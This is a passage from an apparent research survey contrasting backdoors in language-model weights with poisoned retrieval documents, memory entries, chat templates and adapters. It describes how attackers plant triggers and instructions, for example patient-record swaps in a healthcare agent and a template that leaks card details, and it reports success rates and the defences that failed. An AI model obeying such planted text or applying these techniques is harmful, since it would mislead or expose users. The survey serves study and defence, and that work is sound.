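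Success also depended on the instruction in the document. A plain instruction to threaten or insult the user never worked. When the researchers added a string of characters tuned to override the model's safety training, Llama 3 produced threats in 28% of cases and Vicuna, another open model, produced insults in 52%. The retriever selected the document almost every time, so the failures came from the model. Chaudhari and colleagues also got the attack to work on Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA product that answers questions about files on the user's computer, without knowing which retriever the product used.

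They describe Phantom as imitating the effects of a training-time backdoor without interfering with training. This resemblance has caused some confusion in the literature. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, list PoisonedRAG as a training-phase attack, although it changes no weights.

Zou and colleagues found several defences insufficient, including rewording the input and filtering out texts to which a language model assigns low probability. Later defences examine the retrieved texts as a group. According to Xu and Parhi, TrustRAG clusters the texts to filter out malicious ones, then compares the rest with the model's own knowledge. The comparison should help with well-known facts, but not with which supplier the company approved for Marlow, because no model learned that in training.

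Another defence has the model answer from each retrieved text separately and then combines the answers, so one planted document controls only one vote. Chaudhari and colleagues credit it with the first provable guarantee against this kind of poisoning, but expect it to be slower and make the system less useful. Chen and colleagues object that voting fails when all the retrieved texts are planted. AgentPoison aims for this, and PoisonedRAG nearly achieves it. *RevPRAG* (2024) instead looks for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, much as Anthropic's detectors did for backdoors in the weights.

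### Instructions, falsehoods and examples

The line in Ostrey's brochure could be an order to the assistant or a false claim that the company has approved Ostrey, and these exploit different weaknesses. An order works because models do not reliably separate instructions from data. *LLM agents security duality* calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse", and Phantom depends on it.

A false claim can mislead a model that never follows instructions in documents. The passages in *PoisonedRAG* contain no instructions, and a model that repeats them is using retrieved text as the designers of RAG intended. A perfect way to stop models from following instructions in documents would stop Phantom but not PoisonedRAG. Some way of judging whether a source deserves trust would help against PoisonedRAG.

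Zou and colleagues compared planted instructions with planted falsehoods. In their smallest collection, the instructions succeeded on 62% of questions and the falsehoods on 97%. Most of the gap probably arose because the retriever selected the instructions less often. In a collection where it selected both almost every time, the rates were 93% and 99%. Zou and colleagues also cite studies in which detectors caught injected instructions with few false alarms. A false statement about a supplier is harder to detect because it looks like any other statement about a supplier.

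Planted text can also consist of examples. AgentPoison's entries are past requests paired with solutions, and the model imitates the pattern when it receives a similar request. Hu and colleagues made a similar distinction in training data when they compared sample conversations with plain statements. The effect of their sample conversations almost disappeared after further training, but a model uses an example in its context without any further training in between.

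Sometimes the model, rather than the retriever, has to recognise the trigger. Xu and Parhi describe attacks on customised assistants in which the attacker writes the standing instructions, including a rule that any sentence with a certain word gets a certain label. That rule is in the context for every request, so the model has to check for the word. This is still a backdoor in the context, but whether it stays dormant without the trigger depends on how well the model follows a conditional instruction.

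### Memory entries that the agent writes itself

AgentPoison assumes an attacker who can write directly to the agent's memory, which few outsiders can do. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025) showed that an ordinary user account can be enough if all users share one memory store. In this attack, MINJA, the attacker only asks questions, and the agent itself writes the harmful records, just as it records everyone's requests.

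One example is a healthcare agent that saves each question together with the reasoning it used to answer it. The attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's prescriptions. He asks an ordinary question about A and adds a remark that A's data are now filed under B. The agent follows the remark in its reasoning and saves the result. The attacker then asks similar questions, including less of the remark each time. The agent keeps making the switch because it retrieves its own earlier records as examples. Eventually its memory contains records in which a normal question about A, without the remark, leads to B's data. Agents of this kind often use feedback from the user to decide what to save, but here the user is the attacker, who can approve the answer.

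Attempts to plant a record succeeded 98.2% of the time across a shopping agent, a healthcare agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The agents then followed the planted reasoning for 76.8% of the victims' queries. The trigger is the patient's number or another term that the victim uses anyway, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the victim's request. The record is supposed to stay dormant when the victim asks about other patients, because the agent retrieves records by similarity and those questions should match other records better.

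In many newer memory systems, a language model picks out what seems worth keeping and rewrites it as short entries, instead of storing conversations word for word. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested the older attacks AgentPoison and MINJA on two such systems, Mem0 and LangMem, and on a store that kept everything. On the store that kept everything, AgentPoison succeeded in 43% to 72% of tests and MINJA in 6% to 45%. Neither exceeded 14% on Mem0 or LangMem. The memory program often dropped the trigger as noise, saved it in a separate entry from the harmful content, or reworded it so that it no longer matched the later query. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AgentPoison, which Wang and colleagues had to adapt because it was designed for direct access to the memory.

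The tests also cast doubt on whether MINJA stays dormant. In the store that kept everything, its records roughly halved the accuracy of two of the three agents on ordinary questions, because the retriever often selected the planted records when it shouldn't have.

Wang and colleagues designed their own attack around how these memory programs process text. Rewriting tends to leave names unchanged, so they used a trigger that resembles a name. They put it in a sentence where the name and the harmful content depend on each other, so that the program saves both in one entry. The attacker can say this sentence once, in a single conversation, to an assistant that a whole team shares, or, if each user has a private memory, put it in a web page or document that the victim's agent will read. With one planted entry among 2,000 ordinary ones, the attack succeeded in 77% to 95% of tests on three selective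 memory systems, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within about four percentage points of the clean system's.

A control test in the same study gives clear evidence that the trigger works by getting the planted entry retrieved. When Wang and colleagues planted the harmful content without a trigger, the memory programs saved it in 87% to 100% of attempts, but it was never the top result for a test question and never affected an answer. With the trigger attached, a single entry remained the top result for more than 95% of triggered queries, even as the researchers increased the number of ordinary entries from 1,000 to 7,000.

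The trigger is also the attack's practical weakness, because it is a short artificial string that few users would type by chance. As with the rare strings that Hu and colleagues planted in training data, the attacker usually has to supply it later, perhaps in a document that the victim asks the agent to summarise. Phantom and MINJA avoid this step by using names and numbers that already appear in people's requests.

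Newer models did not resist much better when they only answered from a memory that another program had written. In one such setting, the attack succeeded in 85% of tests with GPT-5.4 and 88% with Claude Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues then tried Hermes Agent, a popular open-source agent in which the model that answers also chooses what to save. The success rate fell to 71% for GPT-5.4 and to 12% for Claude, which saved the planted content in only 20% of attempts.

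They conclude that safety training helps more when a model is choosing what to remember than when it is using what it remembers. The agent and the memory system changed along with the model's role, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. But the figures for Claude fit the explanation, because the attack still worked in about 60% of the cases where the entry got into memory.

Filters gave limited protection. Wang and colleagues discarded entries to which a small language model assigned low probability. At the strictest setting, the attack still succeeded in 40% of tests, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 71%. Rewording both the entries and the queries stopped AgentPoison completely, but MemPoison's success rate was still 77% to 89%.

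### Web pages and emails

An attacker who plants text on the web may not know which systems will read it or what retriever they use. Greshake and colleagues, who introduced indirect prompt injection in 2023, listed several ways around this. The attacker can push a page up the search rankings, send an email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or trick a user into pasting the text into a chatbot. With Bing Chat, the user only had to open the page for its text to enter the context. Whatever brings the text into the context then triggers the behaviour, so the attacker doesn't need a special string.

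Greshake and colleagues wrote their injections in plain language and observed that it could be enough to state a goal and let the model work out the steps. This takes much less effort than tuning documents as in *Phantom*. They demonstrated the attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4, but gave no success rates, and the systems date from early 2023. They also anticipated later attacks on memory, warning that an injected instruction could make an assistant copy it into memory, so that it returns in later sessions. Wang and colleagues propose the same route for private memories.

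Both kinds of problem have since appeared in real systems. An email was enough to exploit the EchoLeak vulnerability of 2025. In 2026, Microsoft found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to try to plant lasting entries in memory. The user's click delivers the text, and a later question about vendors acts as the cue. Microsoft's count of attempts does not measure $\rho$ or $\alpha$, but it shows that businesses will try this without the optimisation that the academic attacks rely on.

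### The two families of studies side by side

The first three rows of the table cover poisoned training data, and the others cover poisoned context.

| Study | Amount planted | Access needed | Success rate | Behaviour without the trigger | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | No fixed limit | Control of fine-tuning | Up to five times as many code vulnerabilities | Much like clean models | Anthropic's models |
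| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | Text in the pretraining data | Worked at every model size | Ordinary text | 0.6 to 13 billion weights |
| Hu and colleagues | About half a million documents | Text in the pretraining data | 92.7% of prompts, at least once in 32 attempts | Planted command in 0.0% of ordinary responses | 0.6 to 4 billion weights (rate is for the largest) |
| Zou and colleagues | 5 texts per question, among 2.7 to 8.8 million | Text in the collection | 91% to 99% (PaLM 2) | Main tests covered target questions only | PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, five open models |
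| Chaudhari and colleagues | 1 document, among over 8 million passages | Text in the collection | 80% to 96% (hostile opinions) | Main tests covered triggered queries only | Four small open models in the main tests |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 to 20 entries, among 700 to 23,000 | Writing to memory, and the trigger in the request | 62.6% (harmful result) | Less than one point worse | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 |
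| Dong and colleagues | Several records per victim | User account, shared memory | 76.8% | Accuracy roughly halved for two of three agents in a later test | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 entry, among 2,000 | Chat with a shared agent, or a page it reads | 77% to 95% | Accuracy within about four points | GPT-4o-mini; six others in one setting |
| Greshake and colleagues | 1 page or message | A page or message the system reads | Demonstrations only | No measurements | Bing Chat, GPT-4 applications |

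The success rates are not directly comparable because they count different things. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if any of 32 responses contains the command, while Zou and colleagues count answers to questions they had chosen in advance. The behaviours also differ in difficulty. Within *Phantom* alone, the rate ranges from 96% for hostile opinions to 28% for threats, so we can learn little about the two routes by comparing gibberish in one study with a car crash in another.

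The amounts planted can't be compared directly either, because they reach different groups of users. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents change weights shared by every user of the model, while a document in a company's collection reaches only that company's users. Most of the studies also start with the text already planted and don't estimate how hard planting it would be. The studies by Dong and Wang are exceptions, since they measure how often the agent saves the planted entry.

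The models differ too, largely because pretraining one from scratch is expensive. Souly, Hu and their colleagues therefore used small models, whereas anyone can test a planted document on a leading commercial model for the price of the queries. To compare the two routes fairly, researchers would need to plant the same behaviour, with the same trigger, in the same model by each route, and count single responses.

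## Cases that lie between the weights and the context

Versions A and B of the purchasing assistant are easy to tell apart because each has one altered part, the weights in A and the document collection in B. But an outsider can alter other parts of a deployed system, and planted content can move from one part to another.

### Standing instructions and chat templates

Suppose somebody adds a rule to the purchasing assistant's standing instructions telling it to recommend Ostrey whenever an employee mentions Marlow. The weights stay the same, as with the customised assistants that Xu and Parhi describe, but the model rather than the retriever has to detect the name. Usually only the company's staff or a contractor can edit these instructions, and they can do so at any time while the system is in use.

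A *chat template* is harder to notice. It is a small program that joins the standing instructions, the conversation and any retrieved text into the single sequence of tokens that the model receives, with markers to show who wrote what. If $F$ stands for the template, the system's output comes from

$$y \sim p\big(y \mid F(s,\, R(q, D),\, q);\; \theta\big).$$

People who run an open model on their own computers often download the weights $\theta$ and the template $F$ together in one file. The file may come from a volunteer who has compressed the model rather than from its developer. Anyone who redistributes such a file can replace $F$ with a poisoned template $F'$ without changing $\theta$. They make the change after training and before the victim downloads the file, so they need no access to the training data or the victim's computers.

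In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the template to add a rule to the standing instructions that every text containing the trigger should be assigned to a chosen category. With Llama 3.1 70B and a one-word trigger, the rule worked on 94% to 100% of triggered texts in four of five classification tasks. In the fifth, which sorted product reviews into six categories, it worked on 36%, compared with the 17% that belonged in the chosen category anyway. Accuracy on texts without the trigger hardly changed.

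Success rates on three commercial models were 91% to 100%. The researchers could not change those models' templates, so they put the rule in the standing instructions instead. The model receives the same text either way, but these results show only the effect of a poisoned instruction once it is in place.

Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, made the template itself look for the trigger. For a conversation $m$ and a planted instruction $i$,

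$$F'(m)=\begin{cases} i \oplus F(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains the trigger,}\\ F(m) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the text that a clean template would give it, so the second condition for a backdoor holds perfectly. With the trigger, an instruction to give subtly wrong answers cut the average accuracy of 18 open models on factual questions from 90% to 15%. In a small demonstration with a shopping agent, the trigger was the appearance of a checkout form. The agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials and then completed the purchase as usual.

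The weights are clean in both studies, so this is a backdoor in the context. Yet the company's test for telling version A from version B would identify the weights as the cause. Emptying the document collection would not stop the behaviour, but downloading a different model would, because the new file has its own template. To find the real cause, the company would have to replace the template and keep the weights. The usual names don't settle how to classify the attack either, since Wang, Li and colleagues call their method a backdoor attack and also class it as prompt injection.

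Unlike weights, a template is text that people can read. Even so, the security scans at Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, missed the poisoned files in both studies. Wang, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times about each of 40 poisoned templates, and it never flagged 35 of them. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing a downloaded template with the developer's original. This reveals any added lines, but it also flags the harmless changes that many companies make.

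### Prompt vectors, adapters and edited weights

A model first turns each token of its input into a vector. Developers can put a few extra vectors in front of these and train them by gradient descent while the weights stay fixed. These prompt vectors enter the model together with the context, but they need not correspond to any words, so people cannot read them like an instruction. *BadPrompt* (2022) deals with backdoors in such vectors. Whoever trains the vectors plants the backdoor before deployment, and leaving the vectors out removes it.

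Adapters, which add extra weights to a model, have a similar mixture of properties. LoRA, a common type, supplies two small matrices $A$ and $B$ for a weight matrix $W$, and the model computes with $W + BA$ instead of $W$. The original file doesn't change, but the model runs with different weights until the user detaches the adapter.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a method for turning a document into an adapter, so that the model behaves as if the document were in its context. If a company used this method on its supplier files, Ostrey's brochure could change the model's weights without anyone altering a training set.

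Planting a backdoor in a model's weights does not require training. Earlier researchers did it by editing a finished model's weights directly. A company could therefore check every training example and still end up with a backdoored model if somebody edited the weights afterwards. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) examines whether a general-purpose language model can make such edits itself, following a request in plain language.

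### Training a model to act as if it had read something

*Context distillation* moves the effect of a text from the context into the weights. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, started with two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, receives a text $c$ with every query, while the other, the student, receives the query alone. Training adjusts the student's weights $\theta'$ to make the following quantity small:

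$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid c, q;\theta)\;\big\|\;p(y\mid q;\theta')\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's output probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they agree. The average is over the training queries $q$.

Ordinary fine-tuning on $c$ would make texts like $c$ more probable, whereas distillation reproduces what the model would do with $c$ in its context. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) illustrates the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list does not, although it soon picks up the pattern when someone starts counting.

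Snell and colleagues distilled the instructions for ten language tasks into a model's weights. Before distillation, the model scored 43.4 for overlap with reference answers when given the instructions and 9.0 without them. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without them, closing about three quarters of the gap.

They also trained a student to perform a different task for each of several code numbers, so the numbers worked much like triggers. When they reassigned the numbers and distilled again, the new assignments replaced the old ones, but only if every number had appeared with all kinds of text. If each number had appeared with only one kind of text, the task the student performed depended mostly on the kind of text, not the number. The kind of text had become an unintended trigger, like the boats that brought out misalignment in the model trained on fish recipes.

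Distillation is useful to developers because it shortens inputs, which saves computation. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies it to instructions and to a model's accumulated experience. If that experience included a planted memory entry, the entry's effect could end up in the weights too. The developer would then have changed the weights based on text that an outsider had written earlier for a different part of the system.

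An attacker can use almost the same procedure on purpose. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, had a stronger model answer questions about a topic with an added instruction to be subtly negative about it. They put the questions and answers, without the instruction, into the training data of Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights. The 520 poisoned examples made up 1% of the data. Alpaca learned to answer questions about that topic as if the instruction were there.

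The study comes close to a fair comparison of the two routes because the researchers also gave the instruction directly to a clean Alpaca model. The table shows the share of answers that were negative about the topic.

| Topic | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, instruction in the context | Poisoned Alpaca, no instruction | Stronger model, instruction in the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
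| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

Planting the behaviour in Alpaca's weights worked better than putting the instruction in its context. But Alpaca followed such instructions poorly, and its poisoned training examples contained answers from a stronger model that followed them well. With the instruction in its context, that stronger model did about as well as the poisoned Alpaca did without it. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that poisoning the weights works better for a capable model. It also doesn't test retrieval, since the researchers added the instruction to each question themselves.

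### Poisoned training that needs planted text

Some attacks use both the weights and the context. Let $r_{11}$ be the success rate with both poisoned training and planted text, $r_{10}$ with the training alone, and $r_{01}$ with the text alone. If $r_{11}$ is high while $r_{10}$ and $r_{01}$ are close to zero, the attack needs both parts.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, poisoned 2% of 100,000 fine-tuning examples. Each poisoned input contained one instruction and then a second one between two copies of a trigger, and the answer given for training obeyed only the second. They then trained the models to ignore instructions in data, as a careful developer might. Finally, they tested the models on data containing new instructions, with and without the trigger around them. An attacker could put such instructions on a web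 page that the model's tools retrieve.

In one test, the planted instruction told the model to output a phishing address. After SecAlign, the stronger of the two defensive training methods, injections succeeded at most 0.4% of the time without the trigger and about 98% of the time with it on each of three open models. Here $r_{01}$ is close to zero, and so is $r_{10}$, because without the planted text there is no instruction to follow. The defence may have failed because its training examples lacked the trigger. In the two-weight model, such examples can teach the language model to ignore ordinary injections without weakening its response to those with the trigger.

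The attack needed both poisoned examples and planted text only because of the defence. Before defensive training, the best ordinary injections succeeded every time on two of the three models. SecAlign still cut the combined attack's success rate to 50% on one model when the planted instruction was to write an advertisement. When the researchers reduced the poison to 0.1% of the data, a weaker defence cut the success rate for phishing to about 7%.

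Here, training makes the model ready to obey text marked with a trigger, and whoever writes the web page chooses the instruction. The same attacker, or anyone else who knows the trigger, can write that page long after training. In the purchasing assistant example, the training data would then contain neither Marlow nor Ostrey.

*Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes PoisonedAlign, a method that uses no fixed trigger. It poisons alignment data, which developers use to train a model towards preferred answers. Each poisoned example contains two requests, and the preferred answer responds to the second one, as if it were an injection. The researchers added 100 such examples to 1,000 clean ones and tested injections across 49 pairs of tasks. An attack received full credit only if the model did the injected task and not the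 original one. On this measure, with one of the two datasets, attacks on Llama 3 8B scored 0.39 out of 1 after clean alignment and 0.66 after poisoned alignment. The model's results on standard ability tests barely changed.

Since $r_{01}$ was already 0.39, planted text often worked without the poisoned training. The clean model had some *susceptibility*, a trained tendency to act on content that has no authority to direct it, and PoisonedAlign increased it. So Version B also depends on the weights to some extent, at least when the brochure contains an order.

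### One text in both places

A planted text can act first through the context and later through the weights. Suppose Ostrey puts its brochure on its public website. The purchasing assistant finds the page while looking up lamps for Marlow, and the text affects that one answer. A year later, a developer includes the same page in the training data for a new model, and the text affects that model's weights.

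The second effect is much less certain than the first. Souly and colleagues needed more than 100 documents to plant even gibberish, so one page would probably not be enough unless many other sites copied it. The wording also matters. Pretraining on an order mainly teaches the model to predict such orders rather than follow them, much as fine-tuning on the list of numbers taught it about lists. A plain statement that Marlow's orders go to Ostrey is more likely to work in both retrieval and pretraining, judging by the results of Zou and colleagues for the former and Hu and colleagues for the latter.

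Periodic training on deployment records can move the behaviour from the context into the weights more directly. Every time version B recommends Ostrey, the system may save a request that mentions Marlow together with an answer that favours Ostrey, which is the same kind of example that somebody planted to create version A. If the company fine-tunes the model on enough of these examples, version B can turn into version A, and deleting the brochure that Ostrey planted will no longer stop the recommendations.

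Shao and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit such training. Acting as a user, the attacker sends an assistant prompts containing injections and gives good ratings to the answers that obey them. If the provider trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to obey injections from others. The researchers did not test this path because they added the poisoned examples to the data themselves.

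### Five scales

These cases differ in at least five ways: where the content sits, when somebody wrote it, how long it stays, how many users it reaches and who can inspect it. They therefore don't lie on a single continuum from the weights to the context. The table compares both versions of the purchasing assistant and three other cases in these five ways.

| Case | Where it sits | When somebody wrote it | How long it stays | Whom it reaches | Who can inspect it |
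|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Weights | Before or during fine-tuning | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Everyone who uses the model | The developer can read the training data, but nobody can simply read the weights |
| Version B | Document collection, then the context | Any time before the query | Until someone removes the document | Employees who ask about Marlow | Anyone with access to the files |
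| Poisoned chat template | Model file, then the context | After training, before the download | Until someone replaces the template | Everyone who uses that copy of the file | Anyone who opens the template |
| Planted instruction after distillation | Weights | Before distillation | Until later training overwrites it | Everyone who uses the distilled model | Whoever still has the original instruction |
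| Backdoor-powered prompt injection | Weights and a web page | Training examples first, the page at any later time | Until either part stops working | Users of the poisoned model whose system reads the page | The developer can read the training data, and anyone can read the page |

A case can resemble poisoned weights in some ways and poisoned context in others. A poisoned template acts through the context, but like poisoned weights, it survives a restart and reaches everyone who uses the file. An adapter changes the parameters the model computes with, but a user can detach it as easily as a company can delete a document from the context. Two backdoors in the weights can also differ in who can discover them, because one may have left poisoned examples in a dataset, while a direct edit to the weights left none.

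Attackers may care more about some differences between the weights and the context than others. Yan and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer who wants to steer public opinion would rather plant the behaviour in the weights than in a hidden instruction, because users can sometimes extract the instruction and investigators can find it in the logs. The developer controls both locations and would choose based on who can inspect the result. Anyone who argues that location decides whether a system is misaligned also has to say which of these differences matters, because the answer changes how a planted template and a detachable adapter are classified.

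## Whether reading a text is equivalent to changing the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that when a model reads a text, its output is the same as if it had not read the text but had different weights. In that sense, Ostrey's brochure changes the purchasing assistant's weights, and version B is a kind of version A. The two versions still differ, because the weights described in the proof vary from one input to the next, whereas the altered weights of version A are the same for every input.

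### The formula for one block

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. A feedforward network then transforms the resulting vector without using any other token, so the context can affect this network only through the attention layer's output.

Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for the current token when a certain text is missing from the context, and let $a'$ be its output when the text is there. The feedforward network begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix $W$. With the text in the context, the product is $Wa'$. Dherin and colleagues looked for a change $\Delta W$ that would give the same product without the text:

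$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = Wa'$$

Their solution is

$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a'-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}.$$

The vector $a'-a$ is the difference the text makes, $a^{\top}$ is $a$ written as a row, and $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $a$, which must not be zero. We can check the formula by multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$. Since $a^{\top}a=\lVert a\rVert^2$, the denominator cancels and leaves $W(a'-a)$, which added to $Wa$ gives $Wa'$. The rest of the network then receives the same numbers as it did with the text, and produces the same output.

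A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of *rank one*, in which every row is a multiple of the same row, here $a^{\top}$. The smallest possible LoRA adapter has the same form, with $B$ a single column and $A$ a single row. Of the many matrices that satisfy the equation, this one has the lowest sum of squared entries.

Real blocks also add the attention output directly to the result of the feedforward network, so the text has a second way to affect the block's output. Dherin and colleagues account for this with a second patch, which adds $a'-a$ to the bias, a vector of weights that the network adds at its last step.

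Dherin and colleagues call the weight update "implicit" because the hardware never calculates it, and the weights file is the same before and after the model reads the text.

### One patch per input

Take a network with two-entry vectors, and let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Suppose that $a=(1,2)$ without the text and $a'=(3,1)$ with it. The difference is $(2,-1)$, and $\lVert a\rVert^2=1+4=5$, so

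$$\Delta W=\frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.8\\-0.2&-0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying the patched matrix to $a$ gives $(1+0.4+1.6,\;2-0.2-0.8)=(3,1)$, as it should.

Now keep the patch and try an input whose attention output is $(2,-1)$. The first row of $\Delta W$ contributes $0.8-0.8=0$ and the second contributes $-0.4+0.4=0$, so the patch has no effect. This is because $(2,-1)$ is at a right angle to $(1,2)$. Most inputs are not, and the patch changes them partly. For any vector $u$,

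$$\Delta W\,u=\frac{a\cdot u}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}\;W(a'-a),$$

where $a\cdot u$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. With $u=(2,1)$ the fraction is 4/5, and the patch moves the output from $(2,1)$ to $(3.6,\,0.2)$.

When the text is in the model's context instead, the attention layer computes a new difference for every input, perhaps a large one for a question about Marlow and a tiny one for a question about holidays. Each input and each token of the answer therefore needs its own $\Delta W$. If the retriever doesn't select the brochure, then $a'=a$ and $\Delta W=0$.

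In version A of the purchasing assistant, one set of altered weights produces the output for every query, whereas in version B each token of each query has a separate patch to the weights that would have produced the same output. Such a patch would become a rule stored in the weights only if somebody wrote it into the model's file, where it would also affect other inputs, as in the calculation with $(2,1)$. Researchers already change single facts in models with rank-one edits of this kind, and Dherin and colleagues point out the resemblance.

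### From one block to whole models

Dherin and colleagues extended the proof from one block to a stack of them. They checked it on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, in which the model must work out the linear rule that connects pairs of inputs and outputs. The model with the examples in its context and the patched model without them agreed to about one part in a million.

Two other papers brought the result closer to the models people use. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to every token position and to the usual arrangement of normalisation layers, which rescale vectors between the other steps. They too tested only linear regression. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, proved it for the designs behind Gemma,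 Llama, Mistral and several other families, many of which lack the bias term that the original proof relied on.

The researchers also tested the method on language. In one of the language tests, they prompted Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and, before every token, calculated a new set of patched weights that incorporated the prompt and the answer so far. At normal numerical precision, the patched model produced the same tokens as the original. At the lower precision common in practice, it matched 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version of the patch raised this to 100%. The method also worked when the context contained an image.

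### Why the identity proves so little

The obvious objection is that almost any difference in output can be written as a difference in weights. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a single weight, $w=2$, gives 6 for an input of 3. Changing the input to 5 gives 10. A weight of 10/3 would have given 10 for the original input, but changing the input did not change the model.

Much of the material for this objection comes from the papers themselves. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes would reproduce the effect of a given context, and that in theory changing only the last layer would be enough. They chose small patches spread over all layers because these are easier to interpret and numerically safer. Their general theorem assumes little more than that suitable weight changes can produce any required shift in the network's output. The result has some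 content, because they also prove that one design has no such patch, but they know of no real model with that design.

The identity also doesn't separate harmful texts from harmless ones. The request for a Martian weather forecast has a patch, and so does an injected instruction that the model ignores, as long as the instruction changes the attention output at all. If having a patch meant that a text had changed the model, every prompt would change it, and "changed the model" would no longer be a useful description.

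People usually want to know whether the model has acquired a disposition, such as a tendency to favour Ostrey, which concerns what the model would do across many inputs. The identity covers only one output at a time. Also, although every text corresponds to weight changes, the proof does not guarantee that a given weight change corresponds to a text, so there may be no document that makes a clean model behave exactly like a poisoned one.

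Dherin and colleagues also make the stronger claim that reading resembles learning. As the model takes in more of the context, $\Delta W$ changes with each token, and they show that this sequence of changes can be written as gradient descent, though they note that any sequence of changes can be, given a suitable loss. Their comparison with real fine-tuning in the regression task is more informative. Fine-tuning on the examples reduced the error in much the same way as putting them in the context, and it moved the weights in similar directions. They also prove that, for a simplified transformer with specially chosen weights, reading the examples is exactly one step of gradient descent on the prediction error, which shows that a transformer can work this way. Goldwaser and colleagues caution that their equivalence doesn't imply that models carry out such a learning algorithm in normal use.

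### Combining the patches into one

Dherin and colleagues expect that no single fixed change to the weights can reproduce a context exactly for all inputs. An approximation may be good enough, though. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, ran a model on a set of example inputs with and without an instruction, recorded the attention outputs $a_i$ and $a_i'$, and chose the one matrix that came closest to all the separate patches:

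$$\Delta W=\arg\min_{M}\;\sum_i\big\lVert M a_i-W(a_i'-a_i)\big\rVert^{2}$$

They did this for each layer, computed a similar average for the bias, and stored the result in the model. The aim is the same as in context distillation, but here a least-squares calculation finds the new weights. The table compares the one-billion-weight Gemma 3 with the instruction in its context to the same model with only the stored patch.

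| Task | Accuracy with the instruction | Accuracy with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |

The last row is closest to the purchasing example, because a line that pairs Marlow with Ostrey is also an arbitrary association. The stored patch held most of the 32 pairs, but its accuracy dropped considerably when the questions used a different template from the examples that produced it. A patch made from Ostrey's brochure might therefore depend on how employees phrase their requests.

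So only some instructions compress well into a single change to the weights, at least with this method and in a very small model. Storing such a patch changes the model's weights in the ordinary sense, for every user and every query.

### Bad examples in the context

If reading a text were equivalent to training on it, at least as far as behaviour is concerned, the same text should lead to similar behaviour either way. One possible test is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in general. Afonin and colleagues reported that a few bad examples in the context can have a similar effect without changing the weights.

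Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, examined what causes the effect. They put eight answers into the context, all giving reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports, in one of two forms. As *demonstrations*, each answer followed a user's question, and the prompt ended with a new question left unanswered. As *documents*, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts to consult. The researchers then asked 64 questions, most of them on other subjects, and repeated the test with ten separate sets of answers for each topic. Another model scored the responses for alignment and coherence, and coherent responses that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment counted as misaligned.

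For each topic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned responses about 30% of the time when given demonstrations and less than 1% of the time when given documents. On 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime, the rates for the financial advice were 28.6% with demonstrations and 1.1% with documents, so the difference did not come from questions close to the subject of the examples. Human raters who didn't know which condition each response came from found a similar gap. When asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model given demonstrations recommended cutting off all social support, while the model given documents suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

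Documents had the same effect once the prompt asked the model to continue in their style. Liu and colleagues tested the documents, and safe advice of matching length as a control, both with and without this request. The table gives the share of misaligned responses on the 35 unrelated questions.

| Documents in the context | Request to continue their style | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
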